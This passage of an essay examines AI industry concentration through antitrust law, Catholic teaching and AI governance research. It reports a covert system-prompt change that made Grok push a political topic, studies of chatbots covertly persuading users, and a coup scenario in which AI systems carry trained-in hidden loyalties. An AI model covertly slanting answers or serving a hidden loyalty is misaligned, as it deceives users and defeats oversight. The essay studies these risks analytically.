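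Akimitsu's framework shows why a concentrated supply of chips matters so much to developers. A rise in the price of an input raises the cost of the final product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If computing makes up half of a developer's costs, a 20 per cent rise in the price of computing adds about 10 per cent to the total. Gallium, a metal that comes almost entirely from China, makes up so little of a chip's cost that even a large price rise hardly matters, although running out of gallium would matter.

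The dicasteries may have been right that a few companies would gain most and wrong about which ones. But Anthropic's loss may be an investment in later market power, since a company trying to grow quickly will often spend whatever it earns. Google and Microsoft sell applications and cloud services as well as developing models, so a specialist developer's results are little guide to where those two companies make their profits.

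Evidence on the businesses that use AI is patchier. Low model prices should leave these businesses with more of the gains from AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at one company and found that an AI assistant increased the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15 per cent. This gain for a business using AI contradicts the strongest version of the dicasteries' worry. But the study covers only one firm and one kind of work, and higher productivity does not establish who keeps the money after wages, subscription fees and competitors' prices adjust.

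In the basic model of *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, the degree of market power among equal firms is one divided by their number. Going from one firm to three cuts it by two-thirds, while going from ten to twenty-five makes little difference. Concentration also produces larger profits that a government could tax and share out, though the paper does not conclude that monopoly is good. Catholics who care most about the universal destination of goods might prefer a well-taxed oligopoly to a competitive industry with nothing to tax, but those who care most about subsidiarity probably would not.

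### What the authorities have done

The most important American ruling so far came from a case about search engines. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search, largely by paying to be the default on phones and browsers. In September 2025 he barred exclusive distribution deals for search and for Google's Gemini assistant, so that Google could not use the same method to win the market for AI assistants. He also ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. But he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, and he was cautious about remedies partly because AI companies had become serious rivals. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

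European cases have also focused on how AI reaches people. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into WhatsApp terms that would shut out rivals to the AI assistant of its owner, Meta. In February 2026 it told Meta it intended to order temporary access for rivals while the case continued. Also in December 2025, it opened a case on whether Google uses publishers' articles and YouTube videos for AI on unfair terms. Opening an investigation is not a finding of abuse. The EU is also rewriting its merger guidelines, which officials were due to complete by the end of 2026, according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*.

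Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. That October it gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the authority to set rules for Google's conduct. The designation covers the AI answers in Google's search results but not the Gemini assistant, though both may give much the same answer to the same question.

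In all these cases the authorities were concerned with who can reach customers and who can get the data or computing power to compete. None of them had to decide whether an AI company was manipulating public opinion.

### Two chatbots

A chatbot could win 80 per cent of its market by being better than its rivals, while also being cheap and treating political parties fairly. Its share alone would put the HHI at 6,400 or more. The company would not be breaking American antitrust law, since it would have excluded nobody. In Europe, its dominance would restrict how it may treat rivals, and the Commission might try to impose duties on it as a gatekeeper, but it would not have abused its dominance.

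The Note's concern would remain. In paragraph 53, Antiqua et Nova objects to the capacity to manipulate, which the company has even if it never uses it, and a new owner could quickly change the chatbot's answers. It is debatable whether an unused capacity is a wrong, but it is at least a risk, and a monopoly court has no remedy for that kind of risk.

A chatbot with 5 per cent of the market contributes 25 points to the HHI, and nobody could bring a monopoly case against it. Yet in a country with 100 million chatbot users, it reaches five million people. If its owner secretly slanted its answers in favour of one party and the slant worked, it could affect a close election. This would fit the dicasteries' fear of "subtle" control almost exactly, except that the owner isn't one of their "few powerful companies". Consumer-protection law might help if the owner had promised neutrality, though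 in the United States constitutional protection of speech would complicate any case about political content.

More competition would give users of the first chatbot somewhere to go if its owner changed. It would do little for users of the second, who already have alternatives but do not know they should leave. Competition improves what customers can see, such as price and speed. Someone has to test the answers to detect a hidden slant, and such a test would be useful for both chatbots.

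### Should antitrust protect democracy?

Some lawyers and economists want antitrust to consider political power directly. Conversable Economist's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines Will Remain* (2025) lists, among the justifications for stricter enforcement, the view that large firms and their owners are dangerous because they can influence government. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a firm the means and the motive to seek political power, which it can then use to protect its market. Pius XI described much the same cycle in 1931. Korinek and Vipra apply the argument to AI that could do any mental work. They expect concentration in such AI to bring an unprecedented accumulation of power, and they see competition policy as a check on it.

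The opposing view is that antitrust should protect consumer welfare, judged by effects such as price, quality and output. The libertarian magazine Reason takes this side in *Meet the New FTC*, which criticises Ferguson for keeping guidelines that abandon the standard in favour of an "anachronistic approach based on market shares". The Congressional Research Service found that some lower courts also read the Clayton Act as mainly about economic welfare, and considered it uncertain whether judges would follow the agencies in giving market structure independent weight.

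The consumer-welfare side has the stronger argument about courts. A judge can estimate how a merger will affect prices, but has no comparable way to estimate how it will affect an election. A vague test of political danger would also give a government a way to punish companies that criticise it. These are reasons to keep the question of political danger out of monopoly trials, but parliaments can still deal with it elsewhere. British ministers, for example, can intervene in media mergers to protect a plurality of owners, under a test separate from the one for competition.

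A plurality test for AI assistants would address the Note's concern more directly than any HHI threshold. It would still miss a company that became dominant without buying another, as the maker of the first chatbot did. The political argument also differs from the Note's, because Zingales is concerned with firms that use their profits to influence governments, while the dicasteries fear what the product may do to its users. A company could do either without the other, and breaking it up would more reliably reduce its lobbying budget than make its chatbot honest.

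## How AI governance judges a small number of developers

The field of AI governance concerns how people should develop powerful AI and who should control it. Some of its researchers fear a worse abuse of power than the dicasteries described, while others would prefer fewer companies to build the most capable models. Their work also provides evidence on the premises about unclear accountability, self-interest and the power to manipulate, which cannot be tested with market shares.

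### One change to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said an "unauthorized modification" early that morning had changed Grok's system prompt, the written instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, the company said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated xAI's internal policies.

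xAI did not disclose who made the change, as Neowin (2025) pointed out. It did say that the person had circumvented its review process. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI promised to publish its system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It had blamed an unauthorised change once before, in February, when Grok briefly suppressed certain sources.

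The Note's explanation for unclear accountability doesn't fit this case. The cause was a piece of text that a colleague could have read in a minute, so nobody had to inspect a huge dataset. xAI knew roughly when the change happened and presumably could find out who made it, but the public had no way to make the company tell them. Publishing the prompts helps, but a slant that engineers train into the model would not appear in them.

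A more recent case suggests that secrecy is the larger obstacle. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Leo XIV blames opacity on concentrated power, but here the company was keeping secrets from its rivals. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk staff. That would be a real improvement, though it would depend on the company's continued consent.

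Rivalry also complicates the premise that companies follow their own interests. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Christopher Olah, who had spoken at the encyclical's launch, was among them. According to The Decoder's summary, their statement describes pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. A company might therefore take risks that its leaders think unwise, a possibility the Note does not address.

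### Can a chatbot change people's minds?

The best evidence on AI's persuasive power comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political instead.

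Ordinary people moved agreement by 4.7 points, elite debaters by 8.3 and the AI systems by about 13. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win a top prize of £1,000. In a later experiment, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3 per cent of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6 per cent for professional fundraisers.

The advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as their sense that the persuader had lied had almost no correlation with the share of inaccurate claims.

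This last result bears on the Note's discussion of manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is sound in principle but harder to maintain when listeners can't tell which of 37 claims are false.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to testing what the dicasteries fear. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, the second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by the equivalent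 of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

Control "as subtle as it is invasive" would presumably resemble the covert chatbot, which was far less persuasive than the one that campaigned openly. That difference would make sense if AI persuades by making many claims, because a chatbot that waits for a subject to come up has few chances to make them. A chatbot that campaigns openly has many chances, but users can end the chat.

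Still, a shift of one percentage point could matter at a large enough scale. Suppose a country has 100 million voters, half of them use the same assistant, and half of those users oppose a policy its owner favours. If the assistant persuades 1 per cent of those 25 million opponents, 250,000 people change sides. In a referendum on the policy, that would change the margin by half a percentage point, enough to decide only a very close vote.

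This calculation could be too high, because an opinion on one economic policy is easier to change than loyalty to a party, and changed opinions drift back. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The calculation could also be too low, because a company could keep up a slant for years and across many subjects. It could leave facts out or choose which sources to cite, which an experiment on covert argument does not measure.

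Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive effects found in experiments have not carried over to the real world. This is somewhat reassuring about campaigns, whose results people can look for, but less so about a well-hidden slant, since nobody would know where to look.

The companies' own choices affect how their models influence people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that several models could either strengthen or weaken belief in a conspiracy theory. Instructing the models to give only accurate information greatly reduced the harmful effect,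 and one OpenAI model almost always refused to promote conspiracies.

These results point to a form of power that involves no deception. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that a supplier can tilt a contest in which both sides have equal access by deciding which positions its models will argue for. The number of suppliers matters because a campaign that one company refuses can go to another. For hidden slants, disclosure is more promising. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), showing people the chatbot's persuasive aim and exact instructions beforehand reduced its effect on all 60 issues, while a simple label did little. However, a company hiding a slant has no reason to disclose it.

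### Taking power without persuading anyone

The dicasteries worried about what AI might do to voters, while Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* about a group that could ignore voters. They begin with the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. The Soviet hardliners who tried to seize power in August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

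AI could eventually do these people's work. This is most plausible for hacking, surveillance and office work, and least plausible for controlling a city, which would take large numbers of robots or armed drones. Armies and ministries also adopt technology slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. If they are right, governments will have time to notice the danger, although a leader planning a coup would have good reason to speed up adoption in the army and the police.

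AI workers would help a coup only if they obeyed the people behind it. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or company could openly deploy systems that obey one person. Someone inside a developer could train in a hidden loyalty, which later systems might inherit if AI builds them. Or a small group could have sole access to unmatched capabilities, such as weapons design or hacking.

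Each faces obstacles. Parliaments and courts can object to openly obedient systems, at least before such systems are in place. A hidden loyalty would have to survive testing and escape the notice of colleagues, and users quickly noticed when someone changed Grok's prompt. But that change did get past the company's review, and a trained loyalty would be much harder to find than a sentence in a prompt. Sole access requires a long lead over other developers. No developer has that today, but a company could gain it if it automated its research first and its progress sped up.

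Finally, somebody has to want to carry out a coup. Most executives and politicians presumably don't, but the argument needs only one who does and is in the right position. The whole chain remains speculative, since no experiment can show that a coup of this kind would work, so it supports inexpensive precautions better than it supports a forecast. The recommended precautions are for developers to build AI that refuses to help with coups, let others check for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions.

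The coup scenario goes well beyond the Note. The dicasteries were concerned with applications that reach the public, while a coup could rely on a model that its developer never released. They describe people who still vote, even if they have been misled, but a coup might make people's votes and labour stop mattering. The number of developers also affects this danger more directly, because one group can have sole access only if nobody else has comparable AI. Leo XIV's objection to a few people determining the morality of AI comes closer to this concern, since he too is concerned with whose orders the systems follow.

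### The case for fewer developers

Sole access is dangerous, but having a few developers has some advantages over having many. A regulator can inspect three companies more thoroughly than fifty, and three can reach an agreement more easily. Fewer companies may also race less recklessly. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman made this last argument with a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

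In the model, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c − s* wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's *s*. Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and considers losing as bad as disaster. The leader then sets *s* equal to its lead in capability, because a higher *s* could let a rival win. With a lead of 0.3, *s* is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

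If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average lead among *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1). That is a third with two teams and a sixth with five, so the average chance of disaster rises from about 67 to 83 per cent. These figures are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single finishing line and a winner who takes everything, while the real lead has changed hands repeatedly. Still, the model shows why a narrow lead might tempt a company to cut corners, and that even two rivals could race dangerously.

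Having fewer developers might also slow the spread of dangerous capabilities. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall published weights, and users can remove the model's safeguards. However, OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier and become widely available. If so, restricting the frontier to a few companies would only delay the spread, and the delay would help only if people used it to prepare.

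Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who support openness and resilience, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. It includes measures such as fixing software before attackers exploit it, whichever model they use. In an earlier paper on open models, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that critics should measure marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what people could already do with other tools. That is the right comparison, but researchers have to repeat it as models improve, and nobody can reverse a release if the marginal risk turns out to be high.

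Concentration also creates safety risks. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that a flaw in one dominant model could cause simultaneous failures in finance, cybersecurity and defence. Having more suppliers would reduce that risk, unless they all built on the same underlying model. The case for having few developers is therefore strongest for the most dangerous capabilities and weak for the everyday applications that the Note discusses.

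### A limit that rivals agree on

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on 30 November 2026 that AI companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. The difficulty with their proposal is that shared limits could weaken competition, which they write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* "helps prevent a concentration of power".

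The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower scores are better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that OpenAI's chart shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 might have allowed both models, although the newer one could do far more.

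Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that the score misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limiting the score would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that the score does not measure. Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors, so each has a commercial interest in which measure the industry adopts. Kaplan's technical objection still holds, because Mowshowitz made much the same point from OpenAI's data.

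A limit on AI capability might not entrench the leaders, because slower companies could catch up if the leaders stopped there. The greater danger is that the leaders could design the safety tests for going past the limit so that only they can afford them. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI has not proposed where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Those details would determine whether the scheme protected the public or the companies that wrote it.

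Courts applying antitrust law are suspicious of agreements to withhold better products. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. American courts tolerate many technical standards, such as those for plugs, but these agreements look more like the engineers' ban.

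In a closer parallel, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021 because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. AI companies that agreed to hold back technology could argue that, unlike the carmakers, they were keeping a hazard from the public rather than a benefit. EU law exempts some agreements whose benefits reach consumers, if the restrictions are indispensable and leave enough competition. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, concluded that cooperation on AI safety could break competition law unless companies designed it carefully.

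Each company could avoid the problem by adopting a limit on its own, since the main American rule on cartels applies only to agreements. Kaplan describes the original proposal, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, in this way. But a company that acts alone can also drop its limit at any time, and private discussions about when to stop could be evidence of an agreement. Congress could resolve this with a law that permits specified safety limits and puts a public body in charge of them. Small developers and people outside the industry should then have a say in the tests.

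### Moving control to governments

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The government had little difficulty intervening in this case, although Leo XIV has said that states struggle to regulate the major AI companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) counted two federal interventions to restrict or delay frontier models within five weeks. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as a licensing system in practice.

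The pope is still right about most countries. The US government had this power because Anthropic is an American company, whereas the Kenyan or Peruvian government could at most block the models locally. Even for the United States, stopping a product is easier than supervising it. An official can order a model's withdrawal without understanding it, but the government needs engineers, access to the company's records and a test it trusts to judge whether the model is safe to bring back.

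The June order also moved a decision from one small group to another. Few people took part in that decision, and it affected users around the world who had no vote in American elections. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on its framework for testing AI models. Davidson and colleagues count heads of state among those who could use AI to seize power. A government that can withdraw any model might also demand private access to the best one.

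Government control disperses power only if the people who exercise it have to answer to others. A licensing agency would be a check on the companies if it published its reasons, faced appeals in court and could not use the models it inspects for its own ends. A president who could give the companies secret orders would have more power over AI than any of their chief executives.
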